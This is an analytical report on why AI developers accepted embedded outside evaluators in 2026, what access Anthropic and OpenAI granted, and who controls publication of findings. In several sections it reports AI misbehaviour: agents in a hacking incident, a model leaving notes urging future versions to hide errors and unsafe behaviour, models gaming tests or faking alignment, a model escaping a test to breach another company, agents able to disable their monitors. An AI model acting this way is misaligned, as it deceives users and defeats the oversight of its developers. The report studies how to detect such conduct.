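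Suppose disclosure costs 35 because it leaks trade secrets. The best developer would be left with 90 − 35 = 55, which is less than the 60 it gets by staying silent, so nobody discloses and the average stays at 60. If disclosure cost 20, the best developer would disclose, since 70 is more than 60, but the second would stay silent, since it would get 40 by disclosing and 45 by staying silent.

The result also depends on what outsiders expect. If they already expect the best developer to disclose, they value a silent developer at only 45, so it becomes worthwhile to disclose, giving up 35 to end up with 55. A developer with the same score and the same secrets might therefore reasonably stay silent one year and disclose the next because expectations have changed. Amodei's pledge may have changed what people expected of OpenAI, which would help explain why Altman replied the same day.

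*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested the argument in a laboratory where disclosure cost nothing. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to report it truthfully or say nothing, and a guesser then guessed the number. The guesser earned most by being right, while the sender earned most when the guess was 5, whatever the real number. In theory, senders should report every number above 1 and guessers should treat silence as a 1.

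Senders withheld more numbers than the theory predicts, and guessers consistently guessed too high when senders reported nothing. These mistakes persisted even though everyone played both roles. Telling guessers how often senders reported each number improved their guesses and led senders to disclose more, but telling them the average reported number didn't help. If people who follow AI companies resemble the guessers, a developer that says little about safety will suffer less for it than the theory implies.

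Jin and colleagues also list reasons other economists have given for why companies don't disclose. A company may avoid collecting information about quality so that nobody can ask for it later. It may even withhold good results, because publishing them would make it harder to explain withholding bad ones later. Both seem likely in AI. A developer that has never let an outsider read its training logs has no embarrassing finding to suppress, and one that publishes a good evaluation of this year's model will face questions if it publishes none next year.

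The theory also assumes that every disclosure is truthful, which readers can't take for granted when a company writes its own report. An evaluator can make the report more believable, but only if the evaluator is accurate and unbiased. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of disclosure research, treats whether evaluators meet that condition as one of the field's main open questions.

Anthropic and OpenAI do act as though leaks would harm them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that both feared evaluators' staff would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. In OpenAI's summer trial, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.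 Such precautions could bring the 35 in the example down to an acceptable level, but they may also reduce what the evaluators learn.

The order in which companies moved fits the theory loosely. Anthropic went first, OpenAI matched it, and Google, Meta and xAI later made weaker commitments. Unraveling would produce this order if Anthropic were the safest company and OpenAI the next safest, but nobody outside the companies knows whether they are. OpenAI also made its pledge soon after the worst known incident in the industry. A company with a damaged reputation can still gain by disclosing if it believes outsiders have become too pessimistic about it.

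### Heading off a law

A voluntary programme can also save a developer money by making a law less likely. If a law would cost the developer 100 and has a 60% chance of passing, its expected cost is 60. A voluntary programme that costs 20 and cuts that chance to 30% would lower the expected total to 50 (20 + 30), saving the developer 10. The programme would save money at any cost below 30. If it also covered 20 of the 100 the developer would spend complying with the law, the expected total would fall to 44.

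*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) offers an economic theory of why companies restrain themselves before a law requires it. Citizens have to spend time and money to get a law passed, and companies can discourage them by acting first, which leaves citizens less to gain from a law. The paper tests the theory on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. Companies released less when membership rose.

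The evidence has limits, even for chemicals. Where conservation groups were growing, companies may also have had more customers and employees who disliked pollution, so they may have been responding to these people as well as to the threat of a law. It's also much easier to count tonnes of a chemical than to judge whether an AI company has given evaluators enough access.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, a paper in the American Political Science Review, reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. If the same is true of AI, the White House Accord was worth more to its signatories than any one company's pledge, and a company with little interest in slowing down, such as Meta, had a good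 reason to sign.

The threat of new laws was growing. On 3 September, nine days before the pledges, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called the summer's incidents a "warning shot" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). The federal government had also begun to intervene without new legislation. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged that it had similar capabilities. She describes the administration as working with few rules and little transparency. A company in this position might well prefer a regular outside evaluator to officials who can stop a release at short notice.

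According to NPR, the Accord signalled no government regulation for the time being, which is the result a company trying to avoid regulation would want. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Trump praised the executives' "tremendous self-policing". But Trump had already rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, so there may have been no federal law for the companies to head off.

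Anthropic's conduct fits this explanation worst. Before the incidents it asked for compulsory testing, and afterward it outlined a stricter law. In November Amodei also opposed most federal preemption, meaning federal laws that stop states from making their own rules. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from liability for harm. A company trying to escape regulation would normally ask for both preemption and protection from liability. A company risks little by requesting a law that is unlikely to pass, but Anthropic didn't have to request one.

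### Rivalry

Competition can stop a company from taking a step it would like everyone to take. Suppose a developer that hosts evaluators gains 25 from fewer accidents and more trust, and loses 10 to delays and staff time. If its rival doesn't host them, it also loses 30 in business to the rival.

| Developer's choice | Rival hosts | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Host | 15 | −15 |
| Refuse | 30 | 0 |

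The table shows the developer's gains. The developer does better by refusing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both refuse and get 0, although each would get 15 if both hosted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise from the rival doesn't solve it, because the developer would still gain more by refusing if the rival kept its promise. They need a third party that can enforce an agreement on both of them.

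People in the industry had worried for years about how competition affects safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes this concern and quotes OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

Anthropic committed unilaterally to hosting evaluators, which no company would do if the choice were like the one in the example. Perhaps it expected to lose little business. If the 30 in the example were 5, hosting would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Slowing down would lose a company much more business, since it gives rivals time to pull ahead, and here companies have acted as they would in the dilemma. They say they will slow down together, preferably with the government's help.

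Experts told Nolan that AI companies want neutral, government-backed guidance to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. A company that hopes for a joint slowdown therefore has a reason to host evaluators first, even at some loss.

Competition can also encourage safety, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects that some candidates praise whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear, which would give its rivals a false idea of what matters in recruiting. As Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei also has a strong reason to believe his account.

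Altman's reply on 12 September could be an example of such a race, since he matched a rival's offer the same day. But a company that wants to avoid an unflattering comparison can get most of the benefit just by announcing a commitment. This might explain why OpenAI promised access quickly but took longer to give evaluators what Altman had described.

Amodei acknowledges that critics accuse his company, Anthropic, of regulatory capture, meaning that it wants rules that serve its own interests. A law that required every developer to host evaluators would remove Anthropic's disadvantage from hosting them alone, and small rivals might struggle more with the cost. But a company sincerely worried about safety would ask for the same law, so the request doesn't show which motive Anthropic has.

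### Pressure from staff

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for slowing AI development, especially where AI systems design their own successors. A copy of the signatory list made that day (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. By the next day there were more than 1,200.

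They weren't yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted only the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Some were much more alarmed in public. Axios reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

The employees who signed the statement were mostly joining their leaders in pressing Washington, rather than pressuring their bosses. Amodei signed it, along with several Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, and Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a message of support from the company. The anonymous signatures do suggest that some employees felt less free than their chief executives to support it openly.

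Resignations are better evidence of pressure from employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Alberto thinks Coxon's departure made safety concerns mainstream. CNBC reports that Amodei's September essay followed the departure of researchers who had spoken publicly about existential threats. The timing is consistent with the resignations having prompted the essay, but Amodei had been working on the subject all year and doesn't cite them as a reason.

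Later events at OpenAI make staff pressure look like a weaker explanation. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was still finalising contracts with assessors. A company that had accepted evaluators mainly to keep its staff happy would be unlikely to fire people in a dispute over evaluators.

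### Lawsuits, customers and investors

California sued OpenAI the same week the company announced its assessors. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. The lawsuit can't have prompted OpenAI to bring in assessors, since the company was already finalising their contracts in October, but fear of such lawsuits might have.

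Fear of liability could encourage or discourage a company from accepting outside evaluation. An evaluator's report could help the company show a court that it had taken reasonable care, or it could give the other side a list of warnings that the company ignored. Economists have made a similar point about drug companies, which may stay silent about possible health risks because the information could be used against them in a lawsuit. A company that worries about liability might therefore welcome evaluators and still want their findings kept confidential.

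The evidence about customers is thin. Amodei says only that they sometimes have the same effect on rival companies as recruits do.

Investors may matter more. Outlook India reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Reuters describes both Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking trillion-dollar valuations in possible offerings. Investors can't easily judge whether a company controls its own models, so an outside evaluator might reassure them. A company preparing to sell shares would also want to know what the evaluator planned to publish.

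Some readers took Amodei's September essay for marketing ahead of the share offering, a view that Alberto mentions but doesn't adopt. It would be unusual marketing, because Amodei told prospective investors that his industry was moving too fast and that agents like OpenAI's could soon take over the internet. The warning may have made Anthropic look responsible by comparison, but it also gave regulators reasons to restrict what the company sells.

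### The charge of reputation management

Mother Jones makes a broader version of the marketing charge against OpenAI. It notes that the November announcement followed months of security failures and plummeting public approval, and that OpenAI kept considerable control over whom and what the assessors could see. OpenAI's conduct in autumn 2026 fits what we would expect from a company that mainly wants to repair its reputation, which is to announce evaluations when it is in trouble and make them sound more generous than their terms.

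Some accounts claim more than the evidence supports. ITPro writes that OpenAI admits political pressure forced it to act. OpenAI made the much weaker claim that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the White House Accord. Mowshowitz, who criticises the terms, says nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

The summer trial is the best evidence that OpenAI wanted more than good publicity. Few people outside the company could have known about the trial when it began, and it let two critical organisations look for faults in OpenAI's monitoring, which they found. OpenAI received a 61-page report and says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards. A company interested only in appearances could have chosen a less embarrassing subject. But the public learned of the findings only in October and only in summary, so the trial was less risky for OpenAI's reputation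 than an open investigation would have been.

These motives can coexist in one company. Safety researchers may want evaluators to find flaws while executives want to calm customers or legislators, and both groups can support the same contract. They would probably disagree once public attention moved on and the evaluators still wanted access. By December 2026, OpenAI's assessors had worked for only a few weeks, and the company was still under too much scrutiny for anyone to tell which group would prevail.

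## What access Anthropic and OpenAI have given evaluators

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. OpenAI gave four organisations narrower access, each for a question agreed in advance. Evaluators had wanted to work inside the companies because some serious risks are hard to detect in a finished model.

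### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Evaluators can test a model without involving its developer if anyone can download it. METR did this with several Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families, according to the list of past evaluations that comes with its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. For most frontier models, evaluators depend on what the developer offers. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get little model access, information or time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

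More time with the finished model would solve part of this problem. But Apollo Research worries about behaviour that appears during training and is no longer visible by the end. In GovAI's account of the argument, a model halfway through training might write in its reasoning that it will follow instructions only for show. With further training, it could learn to plan the same thing without writing it down, or to describe the plan in innocent words. An evaluator with only the final checkpoint would find nothing suspicious. Access to earlier checkpoints would let the evaluator see the reasoning change and look for the training data that changed it.

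There is some evidence that training can produce this kind of behaviour. GovAI cites a study in which the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model said it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20% during one phase of training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. Researchers could still see the behaviour in both cases, so neither example shows that it later becomes invisible.

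A model that Anthropic calls "Hacker-Opus" is closer to what Apollo fears. Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe misalignment in it, according to GovAI, yet it was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Apollo Research (2026) had noted in May that, under the EU's code, developers should minimise the risk of a model deceiving its evaluators, and that models' awareness of tests makes this difficult.

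Apollo also argues that giving access to checkpoints needn't burden developers much. Evaluators can query a checkpoint the same way they query a released model, and their tests can run while training continues, so the release isn't delayed. A small sample of training tasks would help a rival much less than the full set would. These are good reasons to share checkpoints, but evaluators could do much of this work remotely.

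The case for working on site is stronger for internal use. The danger from an AI agent inside a company depends on which tools it has, which systems it can log in to and who checks its work. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in sandboxes (closed computing environments). An outsider with only a copy of the model couldn't tell which agents these are or whether the others need more containment. The company could build a replica of its systems for outsiders, but the real systems change constantly, and evaluators would have to trust that the replica matched. A developer may also use a model internally without planning to release it, in which case a test tied to public release would never happen.

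GovAI considers deeper access to sensitive information the main benefit of embedding evaluators, and better security makes that access possible. Remote evaluators need keys that work over the internet and can be stolen. If the evaluators come to the company, it can lend them its own laptops, log what they do and check what leaves the building. Inspectors from the European Central Bank already work like this, in a lockable room with read-only access to the inspected bank's systems. For anything too sensitive to send out, bringing evaluators into the building is probably the safer option.

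Companies have reason to hesitate, because evaluators may overhear conversations unrelated to their work, and staff may tell them about concerns they've never raised with a manager. A court may also order the release of what the evaluators wrote, as happened when the American bank Capital One had to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Only companies that volunteer take on these risks, and GovAI acknowledges that this could discourage them from taking part. It suggests agreeing in advance that evaluators will warn the company of any legal demand and ask the court for confidential treatment. That would help, but a court could still order the material released.

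Evaluators are also scarce, so anyone who spends months at one developer has less time for other work, such as testing another company's models before release. GovAI still concludes that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks.

### What "employee-like" could mean

Employees' access varies by role, so GovAI recommends that evaluators have the same access as employees who carry out similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, who study whether models do what their developers intend. If evaluators ask for other access, the company should grant it unless it has a specific reason to refuse, and should tell them that reason.

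This recommendation belongs to a longer list. GovAI identifies seven questions that a company and its evaluators should settle before they start:

1. Which systems and practices may the evaluators examine? GovAI wants them to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents can do, and the alignment of the models.
2. How will they gather information? GovAI recommends combining direct use of the company's systems, contact with staff, and internal documents.
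3. How long will they stay? The options are a fixed period, a period that lasts until the work is done, or a continuous presence.
4. When will they come? If they aren't there continuously, they could come when the company invites them, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced.
5. What terms will govern the work? These include rights of access, security rules, safeguards for independence and legal protection for the evaluators.
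6. What will the public learn? GovAI wants detailed reports at least every quarter.
7. Who hears about serious or unresolved concerns? GovAI would send them first to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and eventually to a government agency if nothing else works.

Evaluators learn more when they can combine sources of information. Suppose a company's policy says that a manager must approve any new permission for an AI agent. The system's records would show whether managers did so, and an engineer might explain that everyone skips the step when a deadline is close. An evaluator who had only the policy would know very little about how the company works.

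GovAI thinks developers should already be hosting evaluators continuously, because models, tools and monitoring change so often that last quarter's findings may no longer apply. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but it can end just as evaluators find something interesting. Unannounced visits, which nuclear and food inspectors use, would show how a company behaves when it hasn't prepared, but they are hard to arrange at a company that first needs to vet visitors and secure its systems.

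A permanent presence also has a drawback, since evaluators who share an office with the company's staff for a year may become reluctant to criticise them. GovAI suggests having colleagues who work elsewhere review the evaluators' findings.

### Two forerunners

Evaluators were getting deeper access well before the pledges of September 2026. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in October 2025, the company shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees, according to METR (2025). In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing how well the company monitors its own agents.

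METR's frontier risk report, dated 19 May 2026 in METR's *Featured Research*, involved more companies but didn't place evaluators in all of their offices. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models with METR. They also gave it non-public information about what the models could do, how the companies used and monitored AI internally, and how fast their AI was improving. Much of this information came from their answers to a detailed questionnaire that METR wrote. METR then prepared a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

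The exercise assessed whole companies rather than single models, and METR designed it to be repeated regularly, independent of product releases, so that it could cover models that stay inside the company. It also allows comparisons between companies. For example, METR found that they differed in how thoroughly they tracked the use of their computing power, which an AI agent acting without permission would need to keep running. But the companies supplied the answers to the questionnaire, and METR had limited means of checking them.

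In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's agents had done during the Hugging Face attack. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones reports that they initially had two days on site, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They used the extra visits to clear up questions and fix weaknesses in earlier versions of their report. They also asked how OpenAI had compiled the data it gave them, and requested a fuller set of transcripts.

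The three investigators had far more material than they could read. According to GovAI, there were about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries on the agents' message board. To read every entry during six days on site, each investigator would have had to read more than two a second, eight hours a day. They had AI agents do much of the reading instead, for roughly $400,000, about the price of an entire audit at the lowest assurance level.

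The investigators wrote that the AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The investigators also couldn't query the model involved in the attack or look directly at the relevant data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had deeper access than anyone testing from outside, but an OpenAI employee investigating the attack could presumably have done both.

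Mother Jones fairly concludes that this was "not exactly a complete study". Still, the investigation suggests that evaluators need more than access, because even with every record in the building, three people would have had to rely on AI tools they didn't fully trust.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic described its system for outside evaluators on 15 October 2026. It set four conditions for evaluating frontier models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Evaluators need enough expertise to notice when an evaluation has gone wrong, for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned. They must be financially and operationally independent of the company. They need access to the models and to information about how the company trained them and how its safeguards work. They must also be free to publish what they find.

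Anthropic offers evaluators three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. The third adds access similar to an employee's.

By mid-October METR was the only organisation in the third tier. SecureBio, in the first tier, was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report and had already published a pilot review of the previous one. CNA reports that Anthropic would consider giving SecureBio more access after this review, so an evaluator may be able to move to a higher tier.

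Accenture's access is less clear. When Anthropic named the company in September, it described access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, was to lead the work, which would include model evaluations, adversarial testing and checks on whether models behave as intended. In October, however, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access. Its talks with Hugging Face were also at an early stage.

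The six METR staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and the same level of access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the company encourages employees to do so. This sharing could be the most valuable part of the arrangement, because an engineer who hears what METR is working on can tell its staff about a problem they hadn't thought to look for.

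Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of its models. Few safety questions depend on the first two, but a new architecture might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would make the model harder to monitor. Anthropic says it worries that evaluators may also work for other companies and could leak the design. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes really justify it, though Anthropic itself decides when they do.

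The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see their work. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it makes it harder to follow GovAI's advice and have colleagues outside the company check the team's findings. The arrangement also uses a lot of METR's capacity, since six people are about a sixth of the staff it had in September.

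On 5 November, three weeks after the announcement, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Tests on a released model couldn't have measured that speedup. NPR reports that the findings raised concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful AI without human help.

### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. The agreements focus on alignment and safeguards while models are in training or in use inside the company. OpenAI said assessors might receive resources including checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems, technical documents and conversations with staff. Each organisation gets only some of these, depending on its task.

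Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers' control;
- demanding tests don't lead the models to attempt subversion;
- the models haven't attempted it during internal use;
- anyone monitoring the models could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

All four are worth checking. Apollo can disprove the third with a single confirmed case, but proving it is much harder because Apollo would need good records of everything the models had done.

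For this work, OpenAI is providing selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes made during training, and cases that its monitors have flagged. UA.News also reports that Apollo can see the results of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for success, along with the available reasoning and rewards. Apollo has argued for examining checkpoints, which requires this kind of material, and evaluators who test only a finished model don't get it.

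However, the limits are considerable. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, insecure or a threat to intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold information just because it is unfavourable.

OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest names. If someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee therefore can't easily tell Apollo about a problem in private. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff. The restriction looks worse given the disputed claim that OpenAI fired two employees over their communications with evaluators.

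Part of the work with METR that OpenAI described was still planned. OpenAI said it intended to have METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would sample checkpoints from that run, as well as records of the model's behaviour in training and testing and of what the monitors caught. Within these limits, METR would set its own priorities and design its own experiments. There was only preliminary agreement on a second assessment, which would examine OpenAI's monitors.

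In October, METR had proposed that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that the planned work was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. Although the plan covers only one training run, it lets METR look for any kind of misaligned behaviour, which Apollo's agreement doesn't obviously allow.

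Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff were to begin in early December and have six weeks. They can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also examine selected tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents explaining why OpenAI considers its models safe. They may also run some of their own tests.

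OpenAI must approve each member of the team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI approved or declined and how this affected its conclusions. If the two disagree, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. GovAI recommends a similar process for serious disputes, but also wants the company to give reasons when it refuses a request.

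Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will use their own software at OpenAI to monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment. Goodfire may see more of the models' inner workings than the other assessors, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and that seems right. Such work can make a model safer while the public learns little about whether the company is managing its risks well.

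### The arrangements compared

The table uses GovAI's yardstick, which compares an evaluator's access with that of an employee who does similar work.

| Arrangement | Question | Time and people | What evaluators can see | Compared with employee-like access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and four developers, spring 2026 | Could the companies lose control of AI they use internally? | One exercise, meant for regular repetition | Best internal models with raw reasoning; answers to a questionnaire | Well short: METR relied largely on what the companies told it |
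| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | What did the agents do in the Hugging Face attack, and why? | Three people; six days on site | Transcripts and message-board entries | Short: no queries to the model and no direct access to infrastructure data |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools on a par with risk teams; open conversation with staff | Close: exceptions for customer data, privileged information and architecture |
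| SecureBio and Anthropic | Is the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report sound? | One review | Material for a narrow investigation | Well short: lowest of three tiers |
| Accenture (Faculty) and Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and alignment | Early stage in October 2026 | More limited than METR's access | Short in October, despite the September announcement |
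| Apollo at OpenAI | Do models subvert control, and would anyone notice? | Six people; four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and flagged cases | Short: four agreed claims; staff chosen by OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | First phase of planned work | Samples of checkpoints, training records and monitoring records | Short: one run, and a narrower scope than METR proposed |
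| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are OpenAI's own alignment tests? | Six weeks from early December 2026 | A handful of models; selected tests; transcripts; safety documents | Short, by Transluce's own account |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What is happening inside models during training? | Embedded interpretability researchers | Internals of models in training | Hard to compare: mainly technical help for OpenAI's researchers |

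### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

Altman promised that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access, but Transluce wrote that its own access is "not comparable". This is the best evidence that OpenAI hasn't yet kept that promise. Transluce negotiated the terms and agreed to work under them, so it had little reason to make them sound worse than they are.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack. She thinks evaluators need to talk to employees because they "help you find your blind spots". This is a stronger objection than the missing documents or models, because evaluators can't request a document they don't know exists.

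Mother Jones objects that OpenAI gave each organisation different terms and has the final say on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, so its harsher judgements may warrant some caution, but its account of the terms largely matches what the assessors published.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns so that the industry can develop good practices. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

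OpenAI is right that the industry has no settled standard. Anthropic has acknowledged much the same about access, reporting and funding, according to Tom's Guide. But this doesn't really answer the complaint, because comparing an assessor's access with an employee's doesn't require an industry standard, and Altman chose that comparison himself. By 16 November, OpenAI could also have followed GovAI's recommendations, METR's proposal or the arrangement Anthropic had announced a month earlier.

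Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on frontier assurances, defended the agreements. She said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims. Six people with four months and four clear claims to test might learn more about those claims than a larger group with no specific focus. An ordinary employee may not be able to see every training run either. But assessors with narrow access can't easily tell whether OpenAI has chosen the right claims, and the Hugging Face attack was a failure the company hadn't anticipated.

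The access announced in November falls well short of what Altman promised in September, and of what METR already had at Anthropic. Altman gave no date, so OpenAI may still keep his promise. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but haven't settled the details. Mowshowitz hopes the pilots will lead to what Altman promised, and is glad that OpenAI chose credible assessors.

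### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers have promised less. A GovAI review of embedded assessments in September 2026 described them only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House Accord later that month, but according to NPR it contains only the looser pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

Google and Meta took part in METR's spring risk report, and xAI has given METR access to its models. But in its safety framework, Google DeepMind says only that it will include external evaluations "as appropriate", which leaves the decision to the company. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported on 16 November that much of the industry's testing still took place in-house. At Google DeepMind, this meant automated tests and attempts by specialist teams to get around the models' safeguards.

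GovAI cites an August 2026 NPR report that a badly configured test had let one of Meta's models reach the internet and break into another company's systems. Embedded evaluators might catch this kind of failure.

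## Who decides what evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators can inform the public only if they can publish what they find. In mid-October 2026, according to CNA, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets. Days later, Anthropic announced terms that gave up much of this control. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company had recently become more open. Evaluators have since published uncomfortable conclusions about both companies, but much of the evidence remains private.

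### From a finding to a published report

An evaluator's contract with a company largely determines whether the public learns what the evaluator found. Suppose an evaluator discovers that a company's AI agents can switch off the system that monitors them. The evaluator drafts a report, and the company checks it for factual mistakes and for information it wants to keep private. The two may then argue about what to remove.

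The company has the most power when the contract requires its approval before publication, and it can then block a report just by not answering. The contract terms OpenAI published in 2025 include such a clause, as does the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers. Approval clauses don't always keep findings secret, and SecureBio has published a review while working under one. But readers can't tell how many reports a company has refused to approve.

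A redaction right is weaker, because the company can remove particular information but has to let the rest appear. In the example, the company might remove the command that disables the monitor but leave in the fact that such a command exists. Readers lose very little if the company may remove only customer data, but a right to remove any non-public information could cover nearly everything the evaluator learned, since evaluators go inside a company to see what isn't public.

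Some contracts also let the evaluator tell readers that something is missing. For example, Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had redacted from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato added that none of this affected METR's conclusions, so readers who know that can trust the report almost as much as an unredacted one.

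A week before publishing its spring 2026 report on four developers, METR sent the companies a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval. It made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies could redact any non-public information about themselves, and METR told readers only about redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions on risk. It acknowledges that some interesting details supporting its main claims were redacted without a specific note. Any company could also have withdrawn partway through for any reason, an option nearly as powerful as a veto.

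| Arrangement | Can the company stop the report? | What can it remove? | What can the evaluator tell readers about removals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 terms | Yes, by withholding written approval | Anything, as a condition of approval | Whatever OpenAI approves |
| METR and four developers, spring 2026 | No, but it could withdraw before the end | Any non-public information about itself | METR noted those it considered highly relevant to risk |
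| METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, November 2026 | It couldn't block METR's overall conclusions on risk | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's lowest tier, October 2026 | Yes | Anything, as a condition of approval | Whatever Anthropic approves |
| Anthropic's two higher tiers, October 2026 | No | Information in narrow categories | The evaluator can challenge a redaction publicly without revealing the text |

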